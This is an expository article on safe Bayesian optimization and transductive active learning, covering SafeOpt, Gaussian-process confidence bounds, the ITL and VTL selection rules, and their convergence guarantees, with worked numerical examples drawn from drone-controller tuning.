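# Transductive active learning and safe Bayesian optimization: the work of Jonas Hübotter, Andreas Krause and co-authors

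## Safe optimization and the SafeOpt algorithm

Safe Bayesian optimization tunes a system by trial and error when a bad trial could do damage. A program uses the measured results of earlier trials to pick each new setting, and no trial may break a safety limit. Transductive active learning is the broader problem of learning an unknown function in one region by taking measurements only in another. Safe optimization involves this problem because the optimizer has to learn about settings that it may not yet try. Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024) worked out this connection in *Transductive Active Learning*. Jonas Hübotter, the first author, was then a doctoral researcher at ETH Zürich, where his master's thesis on the same subject had won the ETH Medal. Andreas Krause, the professor who leads Hübotter's research group, had already co-written SafeOpt, the 2015 algorithm on which much of the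 later work in safe Bayesian optimization builds.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned the position controller of a small drone, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The controller uses two multipliers, called gains, to turn the drone's position error and velocity into a desired tilt. The best gains depend on time delays and on a proprietary on-board controller for which the researchers had no model, so they had to judge a pair of gains by flying the drone with it. They had 10,000 pairs to choose from, some of which would certainly crash the drone. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have started with the pair (0.1, 0.1), where its model was most uncertain, and that pair makes the drone unstable.

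Write x for a setting, f(x) for how well it performs and g(x) for a measure of safety, shifted so that the limit sits at zero. The problem is then

maximize f(x) subject to g(x) ≥ 0,

where f and g are both unknown, each trial gives only noisy measurements of them, and every trial must itself satisfy g(x) ≥ 0. This last condition is the unusual one. In much of constrained optimization a trial that violates a constraint is merely wasted. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, reserve the term "safety constraint" for cases where a violation has serious consequences, such as broken equipment or a death.

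Someone has to choose g, and a poor choice can make the search unsafe even if the rest of the method works. The original SafeOpt used a single function and counted a setting as safe if its performance stayed above a threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) describes an experiment on a second drone controller that shows why this may not be enough. With tracking error as the only measure of safety, aggressive settings counted as safe because they follow a target closely, and the run ended in a serious crash. The researchers then added a separate constraint that capped the drone's angular velocity at 0.5 radians per second, and the search did not reach the dangerous settings. Their version of SafeOpt allows any number of such constraints, but one is enough to explain how it works.

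### Gaussian processes and confidence bounds

SafeOpt judges untried settings with a Gaussian process, a probability model over functions that gives a mean and a variance for the unknown value at every point. The mean serves as the prediction, and the variance determines its margin of error. The model depends mainly on its kernel k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the values at two points vary together. Commonly used kernels are large for nearby settings and close to zero for distant ones, and a length scale controls how quickly they fall with distance. For the drone's gains, which ranged from −0.6 to 0.1, Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a length scale of 0.05, thereby assuming that a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain can alter performance a great deal.

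Suppose the optimizer has taken n measurements, collected in a list yₙ, with noise of variance σ², and that the model's mean was zero everywhere at the start. The updated mean and variance at any point x are

μₙ(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + σ²I)⁻¹ yₙ

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(x)

Here kₙ(x) lists the kernel values between x and each measured point, Kₙ is the matrix of kernel values among the measured points, and I is the identity matrix. The measured values yₙ appear only in the formula for the mean, so the variance depends on where the measurements were taken but not on their results. With a fixed kernel, one can therefore calculate before a trial how much it will reduce the uncertainty at any other point.

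The confidence bounds are the mean plus or minus β standard deviations:

lₙ(x) = μₙ(x) − β σₙ(x) and uₙ(x) = μₙ(x) + β σₙ(x)

For example, suppose that β = 2, the starting variance is 1 everywhere, there is no noise, and a single trial gives g = 1. At a neighbouring setting whose correlation with the tried one is 0.9, the mean is 0.9 and the variance is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the standard deviation is about 0.44. The bounds are about 0.03 and 1.77, and the neighbour counts as safe because the lower bound is just above zero. A little further away, where the correlation is 0.8, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6. The lower bound there is −0.4, so that setting does not count as safe, even though its mean is above zero.

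The same arithmetic explains why the user must supply a seed set, one or more settings known to be safe from information outside the model. Before any trial, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1 at every setting, so the lower bound is −2 everywhere and no setting passes the safety test. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about zero-mean models in general. In robotics, a simulation or an engineer's knowledge can often provide a seed set. The drone started from gains of −0.4 and −0.4, with which it could fly, though badly.

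How large must β be? The theory assumes that the true function is regular in a sense that the kernel fixes. Roughly, one can build it out of weighted copies of the kernel, and a number called its norm, which measures the size of those weights, is at most some known B. Berkenkamp and colleagues take over a result by which it is then enough to set

β = B + 4σ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

for the true values to lie within the bounds at all settings and in all rounds together, with probability at least 1 − δ. The symbol γ stands for the information capacity, here the most information that the measurements so far could have given about the function if one had placed them as well as possible. The function need not be random. An adversary could have picked it, provided the norm stays below B. In the drone flights the researchers simply used β = 2, and whether bounds like that hold in practice is a separate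 matter.

### The steps of SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, also assume that the user knows a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the function can change with distance. The algorithm works on a finite list of settings and repeats the same steps in every round.

SafeOpt starts by recalculating the confidence bounds. For each setting it keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so a lower bound never falls and an upper bound never rises.

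It then extends the safe set. A setting x′ joins if some setting x already in the set satisfies

l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0,

where l is the lower bound on g and d is distance. Suppose that x has a lower bound of 0.6 and that L is 2. Moving away from x, g can lose at most 2 per unit of distance, so it cannot drop below zero within 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. The one point certifies everything within that distance. With L = 6 it would certify only a radius of 0.1. A cautious value of L makes for slow progress, and a value below the true one makes the certificates worthless.

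The algorithm marks the maximizers inside the safe set, which are the settings that could still be the best. A setting is a maximizer if its upper bound on f is at least as high as the highest lower bound on f in the set. If the highest lower bound is 5, a setting with bounds of 3 and 4.8 is excluded, while one with bounds of 2 and 6 is kept.

SafeOpt also marks the expanders, the safe settings from which the safe set might grow. The test is optimistic in that a safe setting x counts as an expander if a trial result at its upper bound would let the Lipschitz rule certify at least one new setting. Suppose the point with the lower bound of 0.6 has an upper bound of 1.0. A result of 1.0 would certify every setting within 0.5 of the point, so the point is an expander if any setting within that distance is still uncertified.

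SafeOpt next tries the maximizer or expander with the widest gap between its bounds. It runs the system with that setting, adds the measurements to the model, and repeats. A user can stop once the widest gap has shrunk to some tolerance ε, and the algorithm then returns the safe setting with the highest lower bound on f.

A simpler rule would ignore expanders and try whichever safe setting has the highest upper bound on f. Sui and colleagues compared this rule with SafeOpt on 100 random functions, with 100 different starting points for each, and the simpler rule found worse settings on average. In some runs it got stuck at a local optimum because it skipped mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set and never learned what lay past them. They also used data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, counting a setting as safe if it produced enough muscle activity.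 An optimizer with no safety rule fell below the threshold fairly quickly, while SafeOpt and the simpler rule both explored a large part of the safe settings. In a third test, on film ratings, SafeOpt very occasionally recommended a film that the user had rated below the threshold.

### What SafeOpt guarantees

SafeOpt is not guaranteed to find the best safe setting. If an unsafe gap separates two safe regions and the seed lies in one, the algorithm may never reach the other. Sui and colleagues therefore measure success against the reachable safe set. They construct this set by starting with the seed, assuming the function is known to within ε at every setting in the current set, adding every setting the Lipschitz rule then certifies, and repeating until no more can be added. The result is the largest set that any method of this kind could certify if it can learn the function only to within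 ε.

Their theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ and has two parts. Every trial is safe, and after n trials the returned setting is within ε of the best value in the reachable safe set, where n is the smallest number with

n / (β² γₙ) ≥ C (R + 1) / ε²

Here R is the number of settings that would be reachable with perfect measurements, and C depends only on the noise. On a finite list of settings, γₙ grows no faster than a logarithm of n, so the left side eventually reaches the right side. This may take very long, because halving ε makes the right side four times as large, and the right side also grows with R.

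The safety part follows almost directly from the confidence bounds and the Lipschitz rule. The other part depends on what happens while the safe set is not growing. The algorithm keeps measuring where the gap is widest, so the gaps shrink. Once all the expanders have gaps below ε, either the set grows or it already contains everything reachable. The set can grow at most once for each setting that can be added, which is where R comes from. Once the maximizers also have gaps below ε, the best setting in the set has been identified to within ε.

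### Dropping the Lipschitz constant

L is rarely known in practice, so it has to be tuned, and setting it too low is dangerous because unsafe settings can then pass as safe. The kernel already contains assumptions about smoothness, so Berkenkamp and colleagues removed L for their drone flights and certified safety using only the Gaussian process. In this variant, a setting counts as safe if its own lower bound on g is at least zero, the same test applied to the two neighbours in the calculation above. These settings make up the pessimistic safe set. Sui and colleagues had already mentioned this as a practical option. They had also described a mixed version that accepts a setting if it passes either this test or the one based on L, for which they could still prove convergence, but with a worse bound.

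Finding the expanders takes more computation without the Lipschitz constant L. For each candidate, the algorithm adds a hypothetical measurement equal to the candidate's upper confidence bound, updates the model, and checks whether any new setting would be classified as safe. Doing this for the whole safe set is slow. Only the most uncertain expander is needed, so the algorithm checks candidates in order of decreasing uncertainty and stops at the first one that qualifies.

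The drone made 30 flights under this scheme, and none performed below the safety threshold. The early flights tested gains close to the starting ones, later flights tested more widely spaced gains to enlarge the safe set, and the last flights searched more finely around the best values. The first controller had been sluggish, but the final one responded quickly and smoothly.

Without L, the safety proof still holds because it requires only valid confidence bounds, but the convergence proof fails. That proof used L to ensure that certain neighbours join the safe set once the model's estimate of g at one setting is precise enough. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that full exploration is difficult to prove with the Gaussian process alone. Hübotter and colleagues call this variant Heuristic SafeOpt and know of no convergence guarantee for it. SafeOpt users therefore had to choose between a convergence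 proof that depends on L, which nobody knows, and a practical method that might stop expanding the safe set too early.

Both versions also choose each trial by how uncertain the model is about that trial's own result. This is an indirect way to expand the safe set, because expansion requires learning about settings outside it. Trials inside the set can provide that information. In another of the 2016 experiments, the drone flew circles at 1 metre per second, and the researchers included speed in the kernel so that what the model learned at one speed also informed its predictions at others. This let them identify safe gains for faster flight before flying any faster, and they worked up to 1.8 metres per second.

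It seems natural, then, to seek this information directly by choosing the currently safe trial that would reveal the most about the points still off limits. Hübotter and colleagues generalize this problem to a setting where measurements are restricted to a sample space S and the goal is to learn the function on a target space A, which may lie partly or wholly outside S. Safe optimization is one of several cases of this setting.

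## Choosing samples to learn about a target region

In active learning, a learner can measure an unknown function f in a sample space S and wants to know f in a target space A. Ordinarily, S and A are the same set. Cohn (1994), in *Neural Network Exploration Using Optimal Experiment Design*, described this as the case where "the only goal is to learn as much as possible". In transductive active learning, the two sets can differ. If A is a small part of S, the learner can skip measurements that are irrelevant to f on A. If A includes points outside S, the learner has to extrapolate, and some uncertainty may remain however many measurements it takes.

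Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with an app that identifies plants. The targets are the plants that grow near one user, the sample space is a large collection of labelled pictures, and the problem is to choose which pictures to train on.

### Older rules and a newer proof

*Information-based Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, traces the general idea to Vladimir Vapnik. In 1982 Vapnik advised people solving a problem not to "solve a more general problem as an intermediate step".

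The selection rules are also older than 2024. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, MacKay (1992) derived several criteria for choosing data, depending on what one wants information about. One of them is the rule now called ITL, for the case of a single target and no limits on where to measure. MacKay also warned that such criteria assume the model's hypotheses are correct and that this may be their main weakness, a warning that still applies.

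Yu, Bi and Tresp (2006), in *Active Learning via Transductive Experimental Design*, chose measurements to minimize the average variance of predictions on test points given in advance. This is the objective of VTL. They mentioned that the test points could differ from the candidates for measurement, but treated the two sets as the same for simplicity. In one demonstration, they selected four points from a two-dimensional data set with four clusters. A classical design method picked points on the sparse border, while theirs picked points that represented the whole set. Hübotter and colleagues credit Seo and colleagues (2000) with using VTL earlier for separate targets, without guarantees. By 2022, "transductive" was an established label, and *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) used it to classify selection rules.

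Hübotter and colleagues claim to be the first to prove that such rules converge, at every target, to the smallest uncertainty obtainable from the accessible data. The closest earlier analysis they discuss, from 2016, covers TruVaR, an algorithm similar to VTL, but it requires the learner to be able to measure every target.

### Information gain, ITL and VTL

Entropy measures uncertainty as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability density. For a normal distribution with variance v, it equals ½ ln(2πe v). The information gain I(f_A; y) is the entropy of the function's values on A minus the entropy expected to remain after observing y. For one target whose variance falls from v to w, the gain is ½ ln(v/w). Halving the variance therefore always gives a gain of about 0.35 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), whatever the starting variance.

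ITL, short for information-based transductive learning, picks the sample that gives the most information about the whole target space:

xₙ = argmax over x in S of I(f_A; y_x | Dₙ₋₁)

Here y_x is a noisy measurement at x, and Dₙ₋₁ is the data from earlier rounds. With a Gaussian process, the gain has a closed form:

I(f_A; y_x | Dₙ₋₁) = ½ ln [ (k(x, x) + σ²) / (k̂(x, x) + σ²) ]

k̂(x, x) = k(x, x) − k(x, A) K(A, A)⁻¹ k(A, x)

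In these formulas, k is the kernel after the model has taken in the earlier data, so k(x, x) is the current variance at x, and σ² is the noise variance. The term k̂(x, x) is the variance that would remain at x if the learner knew f exactly on A. Information gain is symmetric, so the learner can compute how much a measurement would reveal about f on A from how much knowing f on A would reveal about the measurement. This takes much less computation, because the reversed calculation needs a single matrix inversion per round, whereas the direct one needs the determinant of a matrix the size of A for every candidate. For p targets and m candidates, Hübotter and colleagues give the computation per round as on the order of p³ + m², with the m² term coming from updating the model over S. If S is very large, the learner can score a subset of the candidates instead.

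VTL picks the sample that leaves the smallest total variance over the target space:

xₙ = argmin over x in S of Σ [ k(x′, x′) − k(x, x′)² / (k(x, x) + σ²) ], summed over x′ in A

This requires no matrix inversion. When S and A are the same set, it is the step-by-step algorithm that Yu and colleagues proposed, with their regularization constant in place of the noise variance. They picked points one at a time because choosing the best set of a given size is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. ITL and VTL are also greedy, choosing the best next point at each step.

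With a single target, the two rules always agree. With several, ITL accounts for how the targets depend on each other, and VTL does not. Suppose ten points are both candidates and targets. Nine have variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.95, the tenth has variance 1.1 and is independent of the rest, and the noise variance is 0.1. VTL measures one of the nine, because this lowers the total variance by about 7.5, compared with 1.0 for the tenth point. ITL measures the tenth, because this gains 1.24 nats of information, compared with 1.20 for any of the nine. The nine values are strongly correlated, so their joint entropy is already low and there is less to learn about them than if they were independent.

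In this example ITL simply picked the point with the largest variance. It always does so when S lies inside A and the noise is the same everywhere. Each candidate x is then itself a target, so k̂(x, x) is zero and the gain becomes

½ ln(1 + k(x, x)/σ²),

which is largest where the variance is largest. This is uncertainty sampling, one of the most popular methods in active learning, and SafeOpt applies a version of it to its maximizers and expanders. If the noise varies, the two rules differ even when S lies inside A. A point with variance 1 and noise variance 1 offers 0.35 nats, while a point with variance 0.5 and noise variance 0.01 offers 1.97. Uncertainty sampling would pick the first point and might keep returning to it.

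### An example with three points

The rules differ more sharply when the learner cannot measure the target. Suppose such a target, t, has variance 1. The learner can measure a, which has variance 1 and covariance 0.8 with t, or b, which has variance 1.5 and covariance 0.1 with t. The values at a and b are uncorrelated, and the noise variance is 0.1.

| Point measured | Its own variance | Variance left at t | Information about t |
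|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 1 − 0.8²/1.1 = 0.418 | 0.436 nats |
| b | 1.5 | 1 − 0.1²/1.6 = 0.994 | 0.003 nats |

Uncertainty sampling picks b, which provides almost no information about t, while ITL and VTL pick a. They would measure a twice more, because repeated measurements average out the noise, and then switch to b in the fourth round, when another measurement of a would be slightly less useful than one of b.

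Even when the learner can measure every point in the target region A, the best point to sample may lie outside it. With a smooth kernel, measurements around A provide extra information about the function inside it, such as its slope. Hübotter and colleagues found that with the Laplace kernel, which describes continuous but jagged functions, ITL samples only inside A as long as all of A is measurable.

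### How far the uncertainty falls

No number of measurements at a and b can bring the variance of t below

1 − 0.8²/1 − 0.1²/1.5 = 0.353.

This floor is the irreducible uncertainty η²(x), the variance that would remain at a point x even if the learner knew the function exactly everywhere in S. It is zero for points inside S and usually positive for points outside.

The speed of learning depends on the information capacity, which now refers to samples from S and information about A:

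γₙ(A; S) = max of I(f_A; y_X) over sets X of at most n samples from S

In the example, the capacity for the target t never exceeds ½ ln(1/0.353) = 0.52 nats. The capacity for a and b has no such limit and reaches 6.4 nats after 100 measurements.

The main result, Theorem 3.2, assumes that f really is a draw from the Gaussian process, that the noise is normal with known variance, and that S and A are finite. If ITL or VTL chooses the samples, then for every target x

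σₙ²(x) ≤ η²(x) + C γₙ/√n,

where σₙ²(x) is the model's variance at x after n measurements and C does not depend on n. For targets that the learner can also measure, η² is zero and the bound shrinks faster, in proportion to γₙ/n.

Theorem 3.3 drops the assumption that f is random. It takes f to be a fixed unknown function whose norm is at most B, in the sense explained for SafeOpt, and allows any noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all n and all targets at once,

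|f(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ βₙ [ η(x) + √(C γₙ/√n) ]

βₙ = B + σ √(2(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

where μₙ(x) is the model's mean. The formula for β is the one from the earlier SafeOpt work with √2 in place of 4. The proof is short, since it only inserts the variance bound of Theorem 3.2 into a confidence bound that others had already established.

For a point outside S, the variance settles at its floor, but the guaranteed limit on the error does not settle, because βₙ grows with n and also multiplies η(x). In the three-point example, with B = 1, δ = 0.05 and γ computed for measurements of a and b, the product βₙη(t) rises from about 1.45 after 100 measurements to 1.70 after 100,000.

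### Why the variance converges

The proof first assumes that the largest information gain available in a round never rises from one round to the next. The latest gain is then at most the average of all the gains so far. These gains sum to the total information collected about A, which cannot exceed γₙ, so the latest gain is at most γₙ/n. This nearly completes the proof for a target that the learner can measure, because a large remaining variance there would mean that a large gain was still available.

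For a target x outside S, Hübotter and colleagues show that a small set of extra samples from S, which they call an approximate Markov boundary, would bring the variance at x to within ε of its floor. They construct the set by running uncertainty sampling inside S until every value of f there is known precisely enough to predict f(x) almost as well as exact knowledge would. The size of the set depends on ε but not on n.

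If the variance at x is still far above its floor after n rounds, this small set must carry a lot of information about x. Because of diminishing returns, the set provides at most the sum of the information each sample provides alone, which is at most γₙ/n per sample. The excess variance is therefore at most a constant times the size of the set times γₙ/n, plus ε. A smaller ε needs a larger set, which increases the first term. Hübotter and colleagues balance the two terms by letting the set grow to about √n samples, and √n · γₙ/n gives the γₙ/√n in the theorem.

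### How strong the bound is

Outside S, the bound approaches the floor only if γₙ grows more slowly than √n. Whether it does depends on the kernel. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) bounded the capacity for common kernels in the ordinary case where S and A coincide. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, improved these bounds for the Matérn kernels, a family with a parameter ν that is larger for smoother functions. Up to logarithmic factors, their upper bound matches the known lower bound. In d dimensions the rate, as given in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021), is

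γₙ = O( n^(d/(2ν+d)) · (ln n)^(2ν/(2ν+d)) ).

The exponent of n is below ½ exactly when ν > d/2. For the very smooth squared-exponential kernel, γₙ grows only like a power of ln n, so the condition holds in every dimension. The Laplace kernel has ν = ½, so it fails the condition even in one dimension. Even when the condition holds, the bound can shrink slowly. With ν = 5/2 and four dimensions, it shrinks roughly like n^(−1/18), so halving it takes about 260,000 times as many measurements.

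However, the theorem assumes finite sets of points, on which γₙ grows only logarithmically for any kernel. The bound therefore always reaches the floor eventually, but the constant C can be enormous. Its main term grows with the number of points in S and with the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of their kernel matrix. This eigenvalue is close to zero when two points are almost perfectly correlated. For two points of variance 1, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the eigenvalue from 0.5 to 0.01, which makes the main term 50 times as large. Refining a grid therefore worsens the guarantee, although the learning problem hardly changes. Hübotter and colleagues also extend the result to continuous sample spaces, but only for kernels that a finite number of features can describe.

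The three-point example is close to the most favourable case, with only two candidates that are uncorrelated. Even so, the constant from the proof is 12.6, and the bound stays above the starting variance of 1 for at least the first 50,000 measurements, but the actual variance drops to 0.418 after one measurement. The theorem therefore establishes where the variance ends up, but is of little use for predicting how many measurements a real problem will need.

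Hübotter and colleagues state the bound on their conference poster in terms of γₙ(A; S), which can be very small for a narrow target. For points outside S, the detailed proof instead uses the capacity of the whole domain, because the small set of extra samples has to determine the function throughout S. That capacity is at least as large as γₙ(A; S) and often much larger, as the 0.52 and 6.4 nats above illustrate. The detailed proof therefore does not show that a narrower target speeds up convergence outside S.

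### When greedy choice fails

The proof relied on diminishing returns twice, once for the falling gains and once for the small set of samples. This property, called submodularity, means that a sample is never worth more after other samples than before them. For ITL, it always holds when S lies inside A, but it can fail when part of S lies outside A.

It fails slightly in the three-point example. Measuring b gains 0.0031 nats at the start and 0.0075 nats after one measurement of a. The measurement removes 0.00625 of variance both times, but this is a larger share of the variance that remains after a. VTL uses the variance reduction directly, so b has the same value both times. But it can also fail for VTL. Suppose t and u are independent, one sample measures t + u, and another measures u. Measuring u alone gives no information about t, but it determines t if the learner already knows the sum.

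Hübotter and colleagues give a more extreme example with three bits. X and Y are independent coin flips, and Z is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The learner wants to know Z but can observe only X and Y. Observing either one alone leaves Z at even odds and so has zero gain, but observing both determines Z. A greedy rule therefore has no basis for observing X or Y first, and if another sample gave even slight information about Z, the rule would choose that instead.

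A Gaussian process cannot reproduce this case exactly, because if a set of measurements is informative about a Gaussian target, at least one of them is informative alone. But two measurements together can still give much more information than the sum of what each gives alone. For example, two uncorrelated samples of variance 1 might each have covariance 0.7 with a target of variance 1. Measuring one exactly gives 0.34 nats of information about the target, and measuring both gives 1.96 nats, almost three times the sum of their separate values. This ratio grows without limit as the covariance approaches 1/√2, about 0.707.

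Part of their answer is to weaken the assumption. A ratio κ measures how far a problem departs from diminishing returns. It is the smallest value, over sets of samples, of the sum of the samples' separate values divided by their joint value. A known result on weak submodularity guarantees that greedy selection collects at least a fraction 1 − e^(−κ) of the information from the best set of the same size. This guaranteed fraction is at least 63% under full diminishing returns, and 29% with the ratio of 0.34 from the two-sample example.

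They also define a task complexity, αₙ, as the latest best gain divided by the smallest best gain of any round so far. If the best gains in three rounds were 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, then α₃ = 0.3/0.1 = 3, and the bound on the latest gain becomes three times as large. A program can compute αₙ as it learns. In the three-point example, αₙ stays at 1 for the first five rounds, even though diminishing returns fails slightly there. But αₙ can reflect a useful combination of samples only after the learner has chosen part of it by chance, and in the exclusive-or case it is undefined because the first gain is zero. It also repairs only the step about falling gains. The step about the small set of samples needs a bound on κ as well.

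Adding all of S to the target space guarantees diminishing returns for ITL, so the theorem needs no extra assumption, and it still covers targets outside S. With uniform noise, however, ITL with this larger target space is just uncertainty sampling, so uncertainty sampling has the same guarantee of reaching the floor. In the three-point example, it would also eventually bring t down to 0.353, after taking many of its measurements at b. The case for aiming at a target therefore depends on how quickly the learner reaches the floor, and the bounds are so loose that only experiments can settle that.

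## Safe optimization as learning about a target region

In safe optimization, the sample space is the pessimistic safe set, because the optimizer may try only those settings. Hübotter and colleagues choose the potential maximizers as the target space. These are the settings that might be safe and might be at least as good as the best setting known to be safe. *Transductive Active Learning with Application to Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Hübotter, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), a workshop version of the paper, makes safe optimization the main application of the theory.

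Write l and u for the lower and upper confidence bounds, with a superscript for the function. After n trials, the sets are

Sₙ = { x : lᵍ(x) ≥ 0 }, the pessimistic safe set

Ŝₙ = { x : uᵍ(x) ≥ 0 }, the optimistic safe set

Aₙ = { x in Ŝₙ : uᶠ(x) ≥ the highest lᶠ in Sₙ }, the potential maximizers

As long as the confidence bounds hold, Sₙ contains only safe settings, Ŝₙ contains every safe setting, and Aₙ contains the best one. The optimizer can directly measure the potential maximizers inside Sₙ, but it has to learn about the others from trials elsewhere. SafeOpt uses separate sets for these two tasks, the maximizers and the expanders.

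### One round

Suppose there are five settings, and the current bounds are as follows.

| Setting | Bounds on g | Bounds on f | May be tried | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.6 | yes | yes |
| 3 | −0.6 to 1.8 | 0.8 to 3.4 | no | yes |
| 4 | −0.9 to 1.5 | −1.0 to 1.2 | no | no |
| 5 | −2.0 to −0.1 | 1.0 to 3.0 | no | no |

The best performance the optimizer can count on is 1.4, the lower bound at setting 2. Setting 4 may be safe but cannot reach 1.4, and setting 5 might perform well but is certainly unsafe, so neither is a target. ITL therefore compares trials of settings 1 and 2, and picks the one that would give more information about settings 1, 2 and 3 together.

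Suppose the optimizer picks setting 2, which is strongly correlated with setting 3, and both measurements come out high. The bounds on f at setting 2 tighten to 2.1 and 2.5, and the bounds on g at setting 3 tighten to 0.1 and 1.5. Setting 3 joins the pessimistic safe set. Setting 1 stops being a target, because its upper bound on f, 2.0, is below setting 2's lower bound of 2.1, but the optimizer may still try it if measuring it would be informative. The next round starts with settings 1, 2 and 3 as the sample space and settings 2 and 3 as the target space. If the user stopped here, the optimizer would return setting 2, which has the highest lower bound on f.

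### The guarantee

Theorem 5.1 makes the same assumptions about f, g and the noise as Theorem 3.3 did for a single function. It has two parts, which hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Every trial is safe.
- If the optimizer starts with at least one safe setting, and the uncertainty above the floor shrinks to zero, then after some finite number of rounds n* the returned setting is always within ε of the best value in the reachable safe set.

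As with SafeOpt, the safety part needs only valid confidence bounds, so it would hold for any rule that picks its trials from Sₙ.

The appendix gives the second part in more detail. Theorem C.34 covers any target space that never gains points as the rounds go on. The potential maximizers qualify, since the bounds only ever tighten. Let n′ be the number of rounds that is enough to bring the uncertainty at the targets close to its floor while the safe set stays the same, and let |S*| be the number of settings that are truly safe. Then after

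n* = (|S*| + 1) · n′

rounds, the pessimistic safe set contains every remaining target that is reachable, and the bounds at the other targets are about as tight as trials in the reachable set can make them. Theorem C.36 applies this to the potential maximizers and derives the statement about the best value.

The proof divides the rounds into blocks of n′. During each block, either the safe set gains a setting, or it stays the same and the uncertainty at the targets falls to the floor. In the second case, any reachable target would have a lower bound of at least zero, so it would already be in the safe set. The safe set can grow at most |S*| times, so the second case must eventually occur. With 100 safe settings and n′ = 50, it occurs within 5,050 rounds. Berkenkamp and colleagues used the same two cases to prove convergence for SafeOpt with several constraints. This proof adds Theorem 3.3,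 which limits the uncertainty at settings the optimizer has never been allowed to try.

The last step is to compare the returned setting with the best reachable one. If the best reachable setting is still a potential maximizer, it is in the safe set and its upper and lower bounds on f differ by at most ε. Its true value is then at most ε above its lower bound. The returned setting's lower bound is at least as high, so the returned setting is at most ε worse. If the best reachable setting is no longer a potential maximizer, the returned setting is better.

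Hübotter and colleagues work out the result with changing sets only for ITL. They state the corresponding lemma for VTL with fixed sets, "for simplicity", so the guarantee for VTL in safe optimization is not written out, although they use VTL in their experiments. The proof also needs approximately diminishing returns, which are certain for ITL as long as every setting it may try is also a target. In the example, this condition failed after one round, when setting 1 dropped out of the targets. The count n* is meaningful only if the number of safe settings is finite. For continuous domains, Hübotter and colleagues instead guarantee convergence to what is reachable in a fixed number of expansion steps.

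The choice of target space determines how much of the safe set the optimizer maps. If the targets are all the points of Ŝₙ outside Sₙ, which Hübotter and colleagues call the potential expanders, the theorem guarantees that the optimizer certifies the whole reachable safe set. Another choice of targets gives a guarantee for finding the safe settings at which f equals a given value.

### Which settings are reachable

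SafeOpt's reachable set depends on the Lipschitz constant. The new one depends on the irreducible uncertainty η. Starting from a safe set S, a new setting x is reachable in one step if

g(x) ≥ β (η(x; S) + ε),

where η(x; S) is the floor on the standard deviation at x when all trials lie in S. The full reachable set comes from repeating this step. Each added setting can lower η elsewhere, so a setting that is out of reach at first may come within reach later.

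In the three-point example of the previous section, the optimizer could measure a and b but not the target t, and the variance at t could not fall below 0.353, which is a standard deviation of 0.594. With β = 2 and a tiny ε, t is reachable only if g(t) is at least 2 × 0.594, or about 1.19. If g(t) is 1.0, t is safe, but the theorem gives no guarantee about it, however many trials the optimizer makes.

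Even a margin of 1.19 seems too low. The upper and lower bounds lie 2β standard deviations apart, but the proof limits the distance between them to β(η + ε). If the model's mean at t were as far below the true value as the bounds allow, t would need a margin of about 2.38 for its lower bound to reach zero.

Hübotter and colleagues' description of the reachable set as "the largest set any safe learning algorithm can explore" is too strong, because their own method can go further if the measurements are favourable. Suppose that g is 1.5 at both a and b and 1.0 at t. After many trials the model's mean at t is about 1.3, so the lower bound is about 0.11 and the optimizer certifies t, although g at t is below the required 1.19.

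Another method can also go further under the same assumptions. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, measure the distance between two settings with the kernel, as

d(x, x′) = √( k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′) ).

With this distance, the norm bound B is a valid Lipschitz constant. In the three-point example, the distance between a and t is √(1 − 1.6 + 1), or about 0.63. If B = 1 and g(a) = 0.7, then g(t) must be at least 0.07, so a Lipschitz rule certifies t once g(a) is known precisely enough. The condition of Hübotter and colleagues cannot hold here, because a function with norm at most 1 never exceeds 1 at a point of variance 1, and the required margin was already 1.45 after 100 measurements with the theoretical β.

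So in general, neither reachable set contains the other. Hübotter and colleagues note that ITL could also use a known Lipschitz constant, which would make its reachable set strictly larger than SafeOpt's, but they leave the details to future work. Without that addition, the new theorem needs fewer assumptions than SafeOpt's, but its guarantee covers a different set of settings.

The set also depends on how long the optimizer runs. A smaller ε directly lowers the required margin, but it takes more rounds, and the theoretical β grows with the number of rounds. A smaller ε can therefore make some settings unreachable.

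### Differences from SafeOpt

Theorem 5.1 gives a guarantee of the same form as SafeOpt's, that every trial is safe and the final setting is nearly optimal. ITL includes uncertainty sampling as a special case, but not the SafeOpt algorithm, which applies uncertainty sampling only to its maximizers and expanders and normally uses a Lipschitz constant to certify new settings as safe. ITL may try any setting in the pessimistic safe set that is informative about the targets, even if it is neither a maximizer nor an expander.

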